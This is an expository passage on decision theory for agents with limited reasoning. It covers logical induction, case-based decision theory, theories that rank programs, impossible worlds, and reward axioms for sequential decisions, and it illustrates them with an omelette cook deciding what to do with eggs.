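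The idea resembles the Dutch book argument, in which an agent is irrational if a bookmaker can sell it a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But a bookmaker who had calculated the digit of π could do this to the cook, so only an agent that knew every logical truth would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the requirement by considering only traders that run in polynomial time and risk a limited amount. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, calls it a "partial solution".

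Several results follow from this requirement. The price of each sentence converges over time, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. The agent learns patterns before it can prove them. Suppose a fast program writes out a series of theorems, one for each day, whose proofs take longer and longer to find. The price of the nth theorem on day n still approaches $1 as n grows, even if its proof won't be on the list for another billion days. And if no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents.

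### Expectations from prices

To get expected values, Garrabrant and colleagues define a logically uncertain variable. This is a quantity that a formula provably picks out, whether or not anyone can calculate it. If X lies between 0 and 1, its expectation with precision k is

Eₖ(X) = (1/k) · Σ P("X > i/k"),

where i runs from 0 to k − 1 and P gives the prices.

Let X be the utility of breaking the prankster's egg into a saucer, which is 0.9 if the egg is good and 0.6 if it is rotten. With k = 10, the cook needs the prices of ten sentences. If his prices are consistent, the six from "X > 0" to "X > 0.5" cost $1 each, because they are true either way. The next three, from "X > 0.6" to "X > 0.8", are true only if the egg is good, so they cost 90 cents each. "X > 0.9" is false either way and costs nothing. The expectation is (6 + 3 × 0.9)/10 = 0.87, as before. Breaking the egg into the bowl still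 has an expected utility of 0.90, so the cook would do that unless he first calculated the digit and found a 7.

A formula can also define a quantity that no program can compute from a history, such as one that equals 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 otherwise. The agent can compute an expectation for this quantity each day from the probabilities it assigns to sentences. Demski proposed using a variable like this in place of a utility function. The agent may update its expectations in any way that doesn't make them too easy to exploit.

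This also lets the agent in Kosoy's example compute an estimate of Ω each day, and the estimates converge. But the results on halting imply that their limit is too high. Some programs run forever although no proof shows that they do, and the probability that a logical inductor assigns to "this program halts" does not converge to 0 for such a program. The agent would therefore remain too optimistic about the button however long it thought.

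### Putting it off forever

The same feature can make an agent trust itself too much. If a program never halts, a logical inductor learns not to expect it to halt within any computable length of time, but may still assign a substantial probability to it halting eventually. Similarly, an agent could become nearly certain that it won't press the button in the next trillion years and still think that it probably will some day.

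Ordinary probability theory forbids this, because the probability of an eventual press must equal the sum of the probabilities for each day. Demski would drop that rule, since an agent can't enforce it by checking finitely many of its beliefs. (Bolker's continuity axiom implies the rule, so Demski has to go beyond Bolker's theorem here.)

Suppose the agent gives the days the same probabilities as before, which sum to 0.5, but gives "never" a probability of only 0.1. The remaining 0.4 goes to pressing the button eventually but on no particular day. As the days pass without a press, the probability of an eventual press falls from 0.9 towards 0.8, and the expected utility never drops below 6. Demski compares this to believing in nonstandard numbers, which the axioms of arithmetic don't rule out and which are larger than every ordinary number.

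In the original example this does no harm, because pressing the button now is worth 10 and any doubt about the future makes waiting worth less. But Demski thinks an agent based on logical induction could delay forever if waiting had some real benefit.

How likely this is depends on the benefit of waiting. Suppose again that a press on day t is worth 10 − 1/t, and that the agent always thinks there is at least a 0.01 chance that it will never press the button if it waits. Waiting is then worth less than 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, so the agent should press the button by day 5. It would keep waiting only if its estimated chance of never pressing the button shrank at least as fast as the benefit of waiting.

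Demski regards endless delay as coherent but says that people who had built a system that behaved this way might strongly object. He wanted to find out how their feedback could prevent the mistake.

### What the construction goes through

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm that produces one. Each day, it does the following:

1. It takes the next trader from an endless list that includes every trader that runs in polynomial time. By day n, it is considering n of them.
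2. It gives each trader several budgets and scales down its orders so that it can't lose more than each budget allows. To do this, it checks the permitted ways of assigning "true" and "false" to the sentences involved.
3. It adds up the orders, giving less weight to later traders and larger budgets, to make one combined trader.
4. It looks for prices at which the combined trader's orders that day could gain no more than 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Over all the days, these gains add up to less than $1.

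Suitable prices always exist if the traders' orders change smoothly as prices change. Without that condition, a trader could profit at any price on the sentence "my price today is less than 50 cents" by buying when the price is below 50 cents and selling otherwise. If the trader's orders have to change smoothly from buying to selling, the trader does neither at some price.

The algorithm finds the prices by brute force. It tests each possible list of prices in turn against every assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences in the combined trader's orders. Ten sentences have 1,024 assignments and about 1.1 × 10²⁰ lists of prices in whole cents, and the right list may need fractions of a cent. Three hundred sentences have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ assignments, the same as the number of worlds for three hundred independent facts.

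Although the agent never has to evaluate a complete world, this algorithm goes through every combination of truth values for a finite set of sentences. It includes contradictory combinations because recognising a contradiction can take a lot of computation. The definition of a logical inductor doesn't require this search, since it allows any method that produces suitable prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory provides no useful estimates of how much computation an agent would need for a given task. It also notes that an agent with limited computing power can't be expected to obey the laws of probability exactly, because doing so takes computation.

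The guarantees also apply only in the long run. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if we set all its prices to 0 on the 23rd day. A cook who relied on it that day would get an expected utility of 0 for the bowl, the saucer and the bin, and couldn't use these values to choose between them.

### Hypotheses that keep their promises

Logical induction assigns probabilities but gives no method for choosing acts, or even for choosing which sentences to think about. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar approach to decisions.

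An agent that knows every logical truth runs into contradictions if its environment can contain a description of the agent itself, as happens in games where the players predict each other. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and one wants their choices to match while the other wants them to differ. If each could work out exactly what the other would do, each could always get the result it wanted, which is impossible because the choices can't both match and differ.

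Their agent considers hypotheses that it can compute efficiently, each of which recommends choices and promises a reward for following them. Roughly, the agent must test each hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that promise high rewards and turn out to yield them. Suppose the cook has a new egg every morning. One hypothesis might recommend the bowl every time and promise an average of 0.95. If the bowl yields only 0.90 on average, the hypothesis fails the test. Another might recommend the bowl for eggs that are in date and the saucer for the rest, and promise 0.92. If following it yields at least 0.92 on average, the cook should do so.

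He can't permanently reject a hypothesis after a few bad mornings, because those results might have been bad luck, or the hypothesis might do better later. But he can test it less and less often. If he tested it on mornings 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, he would test it infinitely often, but only eleven times in the first 1,024 mornings.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem about the strategies that several such agents can settle on when they play against each other. Folk theorems generally show that players who meet repeatedly can sustain many different outcomes, as long as each gets at least as much as it could secure alone. In the game with your twin, you can secure a payoff of 1 by acting nastily, and you each get 5 if you both act nicely, so mutual niceness meets that condition.

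This theory requires much less than a complete ranking of acts or propositions. The cook only has to choose among the options he has each morning, and he learns their value from the rewards he receives. He never has to consider a good omelette made with a rotten egg. But the agent must be able to observe its rewards, and if a hypothesis predicts that the button will be pressed some day, no observation could ever show the agent that the prediction is false.

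## Theories that start without states: programs and remembered cases

The cook who tests hypotheses each morning never needs a table of states, and two theories from economics also start without one. In the first, the agent ranks instructions such as "if the egg smells, throw it away; otherwise break it into the bowl", and a theorist works out the states afterwards. The second has no states, and the agent compares acts by how well they went in situations it remembers.

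### Ranking programs

Blume, Easley and Halpern's *Constructive Decision Theory* (2021) starts from the observation that people describe their decisions in ordinary language. For example, an investor wonders whether her broker recommends a share, and chooses between buying it and doing nothing. A theorist can turn this into a table of states and outcomes, but the investor might not draw up the same table.

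Blume and colleagues' agent has a finite stock of primitive tests, which are true-or-false statements such as "the egg smells". It can combine tests using "and" and "not". It also has a finite stock of primitive choices, such as breaking the egg into the bowl. If t is a test and a and b are choices, then "if t then a else b" is also a choice, so the agent can nest these instructions. Blume and colleagues treat choices as programs in a very simple programming language. A richer version of the language also lets the agent pick between programs at random, with given probabilities.

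A program is a string of symbols, and an interpretation gives it meaning by supplying a set of states, the states in which each test is true, and the outcome of each primitive choice in each state. Under an interpretation, the program "if t then a else b" yields a's outcome in states where t is true and b's outcome in all other states, so it is an act in Savage's sense. For now, we assume interpretations follow the usual rules for "and" and "not".

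The agent may also assume that some tests are always true, such as "every egg that smells also floats". Blume and colleagues call these the agent's theory, and an interpretation must make them true in every state. An agent with different beliefs about eggs would have a different theory, and might distinguish two programs that the first agent regards as equivalent.

### Cancellation

The main axiom compares two equally long lists of programs. Suppose that, however the tests turn out, both lists prescribe the same primitive choices the same number of times. If the agent finds each program before the last in the first list at least as good as its partner in the second, then it must find the last program in the second list at least as good as the last program in the first. Otherwise it would favour the first list throughout, although both lists prescribe the same choices.

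Four programs with one test illustrate the axiom:

| Program | Egg smells | Egg doesn't smell |
|---|---|---|
| F | Throw away | Bowl |
| G | Bowl | Throw away |
| H | Bowl | Bowl |
| K | Throw away | Throw away |

Whether or not the egg smells, one of F and G prescribes using the bowl and the other prescribes throwing the egg away. The same is true of H and K. If the cook finds F at least as good as H, he must therefore find K at least as good as G. This is reasonable because both comparisons depend only on what he would rather do with a smelly egg. In this example, cancellation gives the same result as Savage's sure-thing principle. It also implies transitivity, as we can see by comparing the list a, b, c with the list b, c, a.

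The axiom is stronger when the lists are longer. Suppose the test is whether a guest comes. The cook prefers "bowl if she comes, saucer if she doesn't" to its reverse, because the bowl's advantage over the saucer matters more to him when she comes. For the same kind of reason, he prefers "saucer if she comes, throw the egg away if she doesn't" to its reverse. By cancellation, he must then find "bowl if she comes, throw the egg away if she doesn't" at least as good as its reverse. Blume and colleagues construct a ranking that is transitive and satisfies the sure-thing principle but breaks this requirement.

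The cook would find it hard to check his preferences against every pair of lists. For a finite set of programs, only lists up to a certain length matter, but Blume and colleagues do not prove what that length is. They reply that an agent can satisfy cancellation without having heard of it. If the agent maximises expected utility according to its own description of the world, its preferences will obey the axiom.

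### Building states from tests

Suppose the cook's two tests are whether the egg smells and whether it floats. There are four possible combinations of answers, and each one, which Blume and colleagues call an atom, can serve as a state. A program assigns a choice to each atom. With three primitive choices, there are 3⁴ = 81 programs that differ in the choices they assign.

Blume and colleagues prove that a ranking of programs satisfies cancellation exactly when some set of states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities represents it. If the ranking is complete, one probability distribution and one utility function are enough, and the atoms can be the states. The proof first finds a number for each primitive choice in each atom, so that adding up the relevant numbers gives a score for every program. For the cook, the numbers might be:

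| Atom | Bowl | Saucer | Throw away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither smells nor floats | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Floats only | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Smells only | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Smells and floats | 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The program "if it smells, throw it away; else if it floats, use the saucer; else use the bowl" scores 0.80 + 0.07 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.94. Always using the bowl scores 0.86.

In the last step, Blume and colleagues let each outcome include the atom in which it occurs, so "bowl, when the egg neither smells nor floats" is a separate outcome. They then choose any positive probabilities for the atoms and divide each number in the table by the probability of its row to get a utility. If the first atom has probability 0.8, using the bowl there has a utility of 1. If it has probability 0.25, the utility is 3.2. The product is 0.80 in both cases, so the ranking of programs stays the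 same.

We therefore can't infer from the cook's ranking how likely he thinks each atom is. This is a more extreme form of the problem Aumann raised with Savage, because the theorist may describe the outcomes in any way that makes the numbers fit. Blume and colleagues accept that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense in such cases only if there is some independent reason to choose those outcomes.

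They also have a version in which the outcomes are fixed in advance, such as sums of money. It uses the language with random choices and requires, among other things, that the agent rank the outcomes the same way whatever the tests show. But there may then be too few atoms to serve as the states. Suppose the cook has no tests at all, and the only fixed outcomes are a six-egg omelette and a ruined breakfast. He ranks "use the bowl" strictly between them. With a single state, using the bowl would always yield the same outcome, so he would have to rank it equal to that outcome. The theorist must therefore add a second state. One of the two states is in effect "the egg is good", although the cook has no words for this.

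### What becomes of the list of worlds

The theorem applies to any set of programs that the agent ranks, provided that its preferences among them satisfy cancellation. A cook can compare only three programs, whereas Savage's cook had to rank all 36 acts, including the impossible ones. The smaller requirement is an improvement for a bounded agent, although many different probabilities and utilities fit a ranking of so few programs.

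An agent that uses the representation to calculate needs the worlds again. Twenty tests allow 1,048,576 combinations of answers, and with three primitive choices, the number of programs that differ in what they prescribe has 500,298 digits. A program that uses all twenty tests can still be short, and the cook can follow it by checking one test after another. But to find its score from a table like the one above, he would have to add up more than a million entries unless the table had a convenient pattern.

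He would also need to know which combinations are possible according to his own theory. Blume and colleagues point out that this problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. An agent that starts with programs therefore doesn't have to rank a list of worlds, but it may still have to compute that list.

### Preferences the agent hasn't settled

Blume and colleagues think it absurd to assume that people can rank every alternative in a complicated problem, so they allow gaps in the ranking. This affects the states, most clearly when there are no tests and only two choices, the bowl and the saucer, which the cook can't compare. There is then just one atom, but one state and one utility function can't represent the gap, because expected utility would always rank the two choices or make them equally good.

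One solution is to use several utility functions, as Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok did for lotteries. Blume and colleagues show that a single utility function is enough if each state specifies both an atom and a way of completing the cook's preferences. The bowl is better in one state and the saucer in the other. The cook has a set of probability distributions over these states, and ranks one choice above another only if it has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

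On this account, the cook making up his mind is like him learning a fact. If he decides that he prefers the bowl, he rules out the state in which the saucer is better and applies the usual rule for conditional probability. He applies the same rule if he discovers that the egg floats, though he then learns something about the egg rather than about himself. The representation doesn't explain how he should decide. It also needs another copy of every atom for each way of completing the ranking, and a large ranking can have many.

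### Different descriptions of the same thing

Because programs are strings of symbols, an agent can rank two of them differently even if a theorist thinks they describe the same act. Barbara McNeil and colleagues found such a case in 1982, when they asked people to choose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some people read how many of 100 patients would be alive right after treatment, after one year and after five years. The figures were 90, 68 and 34 for surgery, and 100, 77 and 22 for radiation. Others read the same results as deaths, so 68 alive one year after surgery became 32 dead. In the first group, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% in the second.

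Blume and colleagues represent "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" as two separate tests. An agent whose theory doesn't connect them can have a state in which one is true and the other false. It can then prefer surgery given the first description and radiation given the second without violating cancellation. An agent whose theory connects them must choose the same treatment under both descriptions.

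This shows that someone affected by the wording may still be maximising expected utility. But the model would fit the opposite result just as well, with more people choosing radiation after reading about survivors. Almost anyone would agree, if asked, that when 90 patients out of 100 live, the other ten die. The gap in these people's theory must therefore come from failing to notice this at the time, and the model doesn't predict when that will happen.

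Blume and colleagues handle faulty logic in a similar way. Few people can see at a glance that "(A and B) or C" is equivalent to "not ((not A and not C) or (not B and not C))". To represent someone who doesn't see this, they drop the usual rules for "and" and "not", and let each test on some finite list be true or false independently of the others. All their main theorems still hold when these truth assignments replace atoms.

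Allowing for logical mistakes requires a longer list of worlds. If the cook uses two primitive tests and three more built from them, representing a logically perfect cook takes at most four states, but representing one who may make any logical mistake takes up to 2⁵ = 32. The theorist can restore some logic by adding rules, for instance that "A and B" is true exactly when "B and A" is, but it is harder to know when to stop adding them. Bjerring observes in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* that worlds without logical constraints easily represent agents that can't make even the simplest deductions, while agents with moderate logical ability are much harder to represent.

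### Lipman's impossible worlds

The economist Barton Lipman had already built a theory around such worlds in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999). He imagines offering someone a choice between $100 and a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is a 1, and otherwise contains $200. Suppose the box contains $200. In Savage's framework, the digit is the same in every consistent state, so taking the box is the same act as taking $200 for certain. Anyone who prefers the $100 seems to prefer less money to more. The prankster's egg, which is rotten if a certain digit of π is a 7, raises the same difficulty. Cozic (2005), in *Impossible states at work*, traces the problem to the models of belief that expected utility theory relies on.

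Lipman gives three reasons against the obvious solution, which is to add impossible states, including one in which the digit is different, and apply Savage's theory as before. First, the agent would have far more to rank, which is an odd way to model limited reasoning. If bets on the first 10,000 digits were available, there would be at least 100,000 states, and the agent would have to compare acts that assign a sum of money to each. Second, it is unclear which impossible states to add, since they might include one in which 200 times 1 isn't 200. Third, Savage's axioms require sensible preferences given any event, and Lipman doubts that anyone has them given that envelope a contains $10 more than b, b contains $10 more than c, and c contains $10 more than a.

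Lipman therefore has the agent rank only ordinary acts on a finite set of consistent states, which leaves out the impossible worlds. The agent has one such ranking for each consistent set of information it might receive. If two logically equivalent pieces of information lead to different rankings, the agent evidently doesn't see that they are equivalent. Lipman uses these differences to work out which impossible worlds the representation needs. If someone takes the $100, for example, the representation must include a world in which the box is empty.

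Like the utilities in a representation theorem, the impossible worlds only describe the person's choices, so the person doesn't have to consider them. But for the same reason, an agent can't use the theory to decide whether to work out the digit. Logical induction at least gives a way to calculate a price for a bet on the digit.

Savage wrote in 1967 that he was inclined to believe that dropping the assumption of perfect logic would "entail paradox", though he couldn't prove it. Lipman's approach avoids the difficulties with impossible events because it never requires preferences conditional on such an event.

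Blume and colleagues think Lipman's theory is probably the closest to theirs. Both theories derive the agent's states from its preferences and allow worlds that break the laws of logic. But Lipman starts with a set of truly possible states and acts defined on them, while Blume and colleagues start with neither. Lipman also assumes complete preferences and treats pieces of information as units with no internal structure, whereas in Blume and colleagues' theory the agent's language determines how its tests relate to one another.

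### Nearly any finite ranking fits

Grabiszewski (2016), in *On the Rejectability of the Subjective Expected Utility Theory*, shows that expected utility theory rules out very few preferences if theorists may choose the states. He keeps the outcomes fixed and changes only the states. Suppose an agent has a complete, transitive ranking of finitely many acts, including a constant act for each outcome. Suppose also that it ranks each act strictly between the best and worst outcomes the act might yield, unless those are equally good. Then the agent maximises expected utility for some choice of states and probabilities.

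To construct the states, Grabiszewski gives each act its own lottery over the outcomes it might yield, choosing the probabilities so that the act's average utility puts it in the right place in the agent's ranking. A state specifies the result of every lottery, so four bets that can each be won or lost give 2⁴ = 16 states.

Most of these states may be absurd, but sometimes the agent needs only a little absurdity. Consider again the box of brown, white and speckled eggs, where no probabilities for the three colours fit the common preference for betting on brown over white and on "white or speckled" over "brown or speckled". Grabiszewski discusses Ellsberg's original version and adds one strange state to it. Applied to the eggs, his idea gives the following table, where "win" means that the bet pays out:

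| State | Probability | Brown | White | White or speckled | Brown or speckled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown egg | 0.33 | Win | Lose | Lose | Win |
| White egg | 0.33 | Lose | Win | Win | Lose |
| Speckled egg | 0.33 | Lose | Lose | Win | Win |
| Strange state | 0.01 | Win | Lose | Win | Lose |
| Chance of winning | | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The last row matches what people choose. In the strange state, a bet on brown and a bet on "white or speckled" both pay out. Grabiszewski suggests that the state's small probability might reflect a person's misunderstanding of the bets or an arithmetical slip. He concludes only that these two choices don't refute expected utility theory, not that people actually think this way. An experimenter could test this explanation by offering further bets that show whether the person takes the strange state seriously.

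His conditions exclude some reasonable people. In one of his examples, a traveller chooses to visit Hawaii, which she might or might not like, over Georgia, which she knows she would like, because she enjoys finding out what a new place is like. She therefore ranks the trip above the best outcome on the list, unless the theorist adds the pleasure of discovery to the outcomes.

Blume and colleagues conclude from Grabiszewski's result that the mere existence of an expected utility representation has "little empirical content". The theory's predictions depend on what the states and outcomes mean. An experimenter who rejects expected utility has tested it together with an assumption about how the subject understands the problem.

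This changes what it could mean to call one representation of an agent the best. Many sets of states will fit the known choices, so a better test is what the representation predicts about choices that nobody has observed yet. Grabiszewski's spinners predict almost nothing, because the theorist can give each new act a new spinner and set its probabilities to match whatever the agent does. The table for the cook's two tests predicts more, because its numbers already give a score to every new program that uses the same tests and choices, and the cook might choose differently from what those scores predict. It also helps if the agent can recognise and use the tests, which we have to learn from how it talks or works rather than from its ranking.

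### Learning from remembered cases

Case-based decision theory does without states even in the representation. In *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995), Gilboa and Schmeidler propose that people often judge an act by how it turned out when they did it in similar situations. Their *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* recommends this approach for problems in which nobody has supplied the states and probabilities and they would be hard to construct.

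A case consists of a problem, the act the agent chose, and the result. The agent also has a utility for each result and a similarity function, which measures how much each past problem resembles the current one. The score of act a in problem p is

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) · u(r),

where the sum runs over the remembered cases in which the agent chose a, q is the problem in that case, r is the result, and s(p, q) is the similarity of the two problems.

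Suppose the omelette cook remembers three relevant mornings. He has never thrown a sixth egg away.

| Act | Similarity to today | Utility of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 0.8 | 5 |
| Bowl | 0.3 | −2 |
| Saucer | 0.5 | 6 |

The scores are:

- bowl: 0.8 × 5 + 0.3 × (−2) = 3.4
- saucer: 0.5 × 6 = 3.0
- throw away: 0, because there is nothing to add up

So he uses the bowl. He hasn't considered any states, and he doesn't need to know what each act would do if the egg were rotten. The agent's memory replaces the list of worlds, and it grows by one case per decision, whereas the list doubles with each new fact. After ten years of daily omelettes, the cook would have about 3,650 cases to go through.

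In the 1992 version of *Case-Based Decision Theory*, Gilboa and Schmeidler emphasise that the theory evaluates any two acts on separate sets of cases. Savage's agent compares two acts state by state, so it can consider how the same egg would have turned out in the saucer, but the case-based cook can't. If he has used the bowl only for very fresh eggs, its high score partly reflects their freshness. He can correct for this by giving those mornings a low similarity whenever today's egg is old, but only if he knows that freshness matters.

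Adding results together also favours familiar acts. Suppose the cook remembers ten mornings exactly like today when one act gave a result worth 1, and one such morning when another act gave a result worth 6. The first act scores 10 and the second scores 6, so he would choose the first even though the second did much better the one time he tried it. He could compare average results instead, but that would conflict with one of the theory's axioms.

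### Aspirations and habits

The zero point of the utility scale affects choices in this theory, unlike in expected utility theory. It represents the agent's aspiration level, which separates satisfactory results from disappointing ones. An untried act scores 0, so the agent prefers it to an act whose results have been disappointing overall, but not to one whose results have been satisfactory.

An agent with modest aspirations may therefore never discover its best option. Suppose every morning is equally similar to every other, and the cook's results have the utilities from his original table. If his aspiration level is 0.5, we subtract 0.5 from each utility before adding. Throwing the egg away always yields 0.65 or 0.7, so if he does this on the first morning, it gets a positive score. The bowl and the saucer, which he hasn't tried, stay at 0, so he throws away the sixth egg every morning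 after that. Herbert Simon called settling for a good enough act "satisficing".

With an aspiration level of 1, the cook keeps experimenting instead. No act exceeds that level, and on average the bowl falls short by 0.10, the saucer by 0.13 and throwing the egg away by 0.345. Each act's score falls as he uses it, and he then switches to whichever act has the highest score. In the long run, he uses each act in inverse proportion to its average shortfall, so he uses the bowl about 49% of the time, uses the saucer 37% of the time and throws the egg away 14% of the time.

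If he then lowers his aspiration level to 0.91, the average shortfalls become 0.01, 0.04 and 0.255, and the long-run proportions become about 78%, 19% and 3%. As the level falls towards 0.90, the bowl's average, he uses the bowl almost all the time. *Case-Based Optimization* examines adjustments of this kind, which can lead an agent that faces the same problem repeatedly to maximise expected utility. The agent can learn to do this without knowing any probabilities, but it needs many repetitions and has to survive its experiments.

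### Ranking acts under imaginary memories

As with Savage's theory, one can ask which preferences would show that an agent follows the formula. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002), in *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory*, derive both the similarities and the utilities from preferences. An agent's actual memory gives only one ranking of its acts, which is far too little evidence, so they ask how it would rank the acts if it remembered different cases. For example, they suggest that President Clinton might have opposed intervention in Bosnia if the United States had not had earlier military successes, such as the Gulf War.

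One of their two approaches uses three main axioms:

- Order: given any memory, the agent's ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
- Combination: if the agent prefers a to b given one memory, and also given another, it prefers a to b given both memories together.
- Archimedean axiom: if the agent prefers a to b given one memory, then enough repetitions of that memory outweigh any other memory.

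The combination axiom excludes an agent that compares average results. Suppose that in one memory, the cook used the bowl once, with a result worth 10, and the saucer nine times, with results worth 9 each. In another, he used the bowl nine times, with results worth 2 each, and the saucer once, with a result worth 1. If all the cases are equally similar to today's, the bowl has the higher average in each memory. When the memories are combined, the bowl averages 2.8 and the saucer 8.2. It isn't obvious that the cook would be unreasonable to switch to the saucer.

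The Archimedean axiom excludes a different kind of agent, such as a voter who remembers that a candidate once embezzled money and won't support him, however many good deeds he has done. Gilboa and colleagues, who give this example, admit that the voter's refusal is quite reasonable. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom has a similar effect.

Their other approach shows how to measure utilities. Suppose the cook is indifferent between the bowl and the saucer, given some memory. We replace one remembered result with a better one, so that he now prefers the bowl. We then find a change to a second case that restores his indifference. If the same change also offsets a different improvement in the first case, the two improvements are equal in utility. Once we know the utilities, we can compare similarities by finding how large a change in one case offsets a change in another.

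These measurements determine only the difference between how similar two acts are to a past act. Whether the cook prefers a to b depends on a sum over all his cases. Each case contributes the utility of its result multiplied by the similarity of a to what he did then minus the similarity of b. Raising both similarities by the same amount leaves that difference unchanged, so it doesn't affect his choice.

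The approach that repeats cases spares the agent from imagining results it has never experienced, but it still requires many hypothetical rankings. With three cases in memory, each of the three circumstances can occur with any of the three results, which gives nine possible cases. If the cook could remember each of them up to ten times, there would be 11⁹ possible memories, or about 2.4 billion, and the axioms allow any number of repetitions. For each memory, he must rank his acts. These are ordinary acts, unlike the impossible ones Savage's cook had to rank, but he has to rank them given pasts he never had.

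### Similarity and new dangers

An agent that just applies the formula doesn't have to consider those imaginary memories, but it does need a similarity function. If it is still forming its preferences, it can't derive the function from them. The cook has to decide whether an egg from the same shop but a different month is more like today's egg than one from another shop last week. If he compares eggs by the colour of the carton instead of the date, he will draw the wrong conclusions from past eggs. The similarity function therefore has to include much of the knowledge that Savage's agent puts into its states and probabilities.

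Untried acts cause a further problem. Someone choosing between two houses she has never lived in gives both a score of 0, even if she knows one of the neighbourhoods well. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) call such results "not very plausible". Their paper, *Act Similarity in Case-Based Decision Theory*, extends the similarity function to compare problem-act pairs, so that she can use her experience of one house to judge another nearby.

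This helps with some dangers, but only if the agent remembers something similar. Suppose the bowl, the saucer and the bin have all turned out badly for the cook, so their scores are negative, and he thinks of microwaving the sixth egg in its shell. He has never tried this, so under the original rule it scores 0 and he does it, and the egg may well explode. If he remembers a potato bursting in the microwave and thinks the two acts are alike, the score becomes negative and he doesn't microwave the egg.

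A cook without such a memory could still expect an explosion by reasoning that the water in the egg will turn to steam and that the shell will trap it. He can't include this reasoning in the formula unless he adds an imaginary case to his memory. To do that, he must decide what might happen and how much weight to give it, which is close to listing states and assigning probabilities. An expected utility maximiser who had never thought of steam would do no better, but its framework would let it include that possibility without inventing a memory.

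### Translating between cases and states

Akihiko Matsui related the two theories formally in *Expected utility and case-based reasoning* (2000). A simple translation from states to cases shows how flexible the case-based formula is. We give the cook six imaginary cases, one for each combination of an act and a condition of the egg. Similarities replace the probabilities, with 0.9 for the three cases with a good egg and 0.1 for the three with a rotten egg, and each result keeps its original utility. The bowl then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90 and the saucer scores 0.87, as in the omelette table.

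We can also go from cases to states. Given the cook's memory, the case-based formula produces a complete, transitive ranking of his acts. By Grabiszewski's result, that ranking fits expected utility for some set of states, as long as the cook also ranks a constant act for each outcome and places every act between its best and worst outcomes. This works for one memory at a time, so adding a new breakfast to the cook's memory may require new states or probabilities.

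An agent's choices on a single occasion may therefore not reveal whether it is consulting states or cases. The two methods still differ greatly in the work they require. To imitate an expected utility maximiser that considers thirty independent yes-or-no facts, the cook would generally need about 1.07 billion imaginary cases for each act. He avoids that work only if he relies on the few thousand mornings he has lived through and accepts that they may not include the case that matters today.

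## Agents that act over time: rewards on histories and target distributions

For an agent that acts repeatedly, the outcome is a whole history, meaning everything it observes and does. If it makes one of ten observations at each step and then takes one of four actions, there are 40 possibilities for each step and 40²⁰, or about 1.1 × 10³², possible histories of twenty steps. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to lotteries over these histories, but their axioms don't relate the utility of one history to that of another, so the agent may need a separate utility for each.

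Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error, uses a much shorter description. The agent receives a number called a reward at each step and tries to maximise the expected sum of these rewards. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be understood this way. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

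The reward hypothesis is trivially true in one sense. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that we can set the reward for each step equal to the change in utility that the step brings, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the history. But such a reward may depend on everything that came before, so calculating it may require remembering the whole history. It is harder to say when the reward can be Markov, meaning that it depends on the latest step alone.

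### The extra axiom

Let t be a single step, and let t·h be the history that begins with t and continues with h. If A is a lottery over histories, t·A is the same lottery with t added to the front of each history. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add one axiom to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four, which they call memorylessness:

A ≼ B if and only if t·A ≼ t·B,

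where A and B start from the state in which t ends. What has already happened doesn't affect how the agent ranks the ways things could continue. If the cook would rather have an omelette than porridge tomorrow, he would still rather have it whatever he eats today.

To see why this leads to a sum, take any step t. We can score each continuation h by u(h) or by u(t·h). By memorylessness, both scores rank all lotteries over continuations in the same way, so they can differ only in unit and zero point. There must then be numbers r(t) and γ(t), with γ(t) above 0, such that

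u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

We give the empty history a utility of 0, so r(t) is the utility of t alone. Applying the formula repeatedly to a history of three steps gives

u = r(t₁) + γ(t₁) · r(t₂) + γ(t₁) · γ(t₂) · r(t₃).

Here r(t) is the reward and γ(t) is the discount applied to everything after t. With 40 possible steps, 80 numbers determine the utilities of all 10³² histories.

Bowling and colleagues derive the same formula from an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. It requires the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries:

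- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise

Setting their expected utilities equal gives u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)], so putting t first multiplies A's advantage over B by γ(t). If B is the empty history, this becomes the formula above. Bowling and colleagues limit discounts to between 0 and 1. A discount of 0 means nothing after t matters, as when a game ends.

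A plain sum of rewards, with every discount equal to 1, requires a stronger axiom, temporal γ-indifference with γ(t) = 1. Under this axiom, an agent with an even chance of two histories doesn't mind which one t delays, even if it much prefers one of them. An even stronger axiom makes utility depend only on where a history starts and ends. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh think this suits chess but not figure skating, where how the skater performs matters too.

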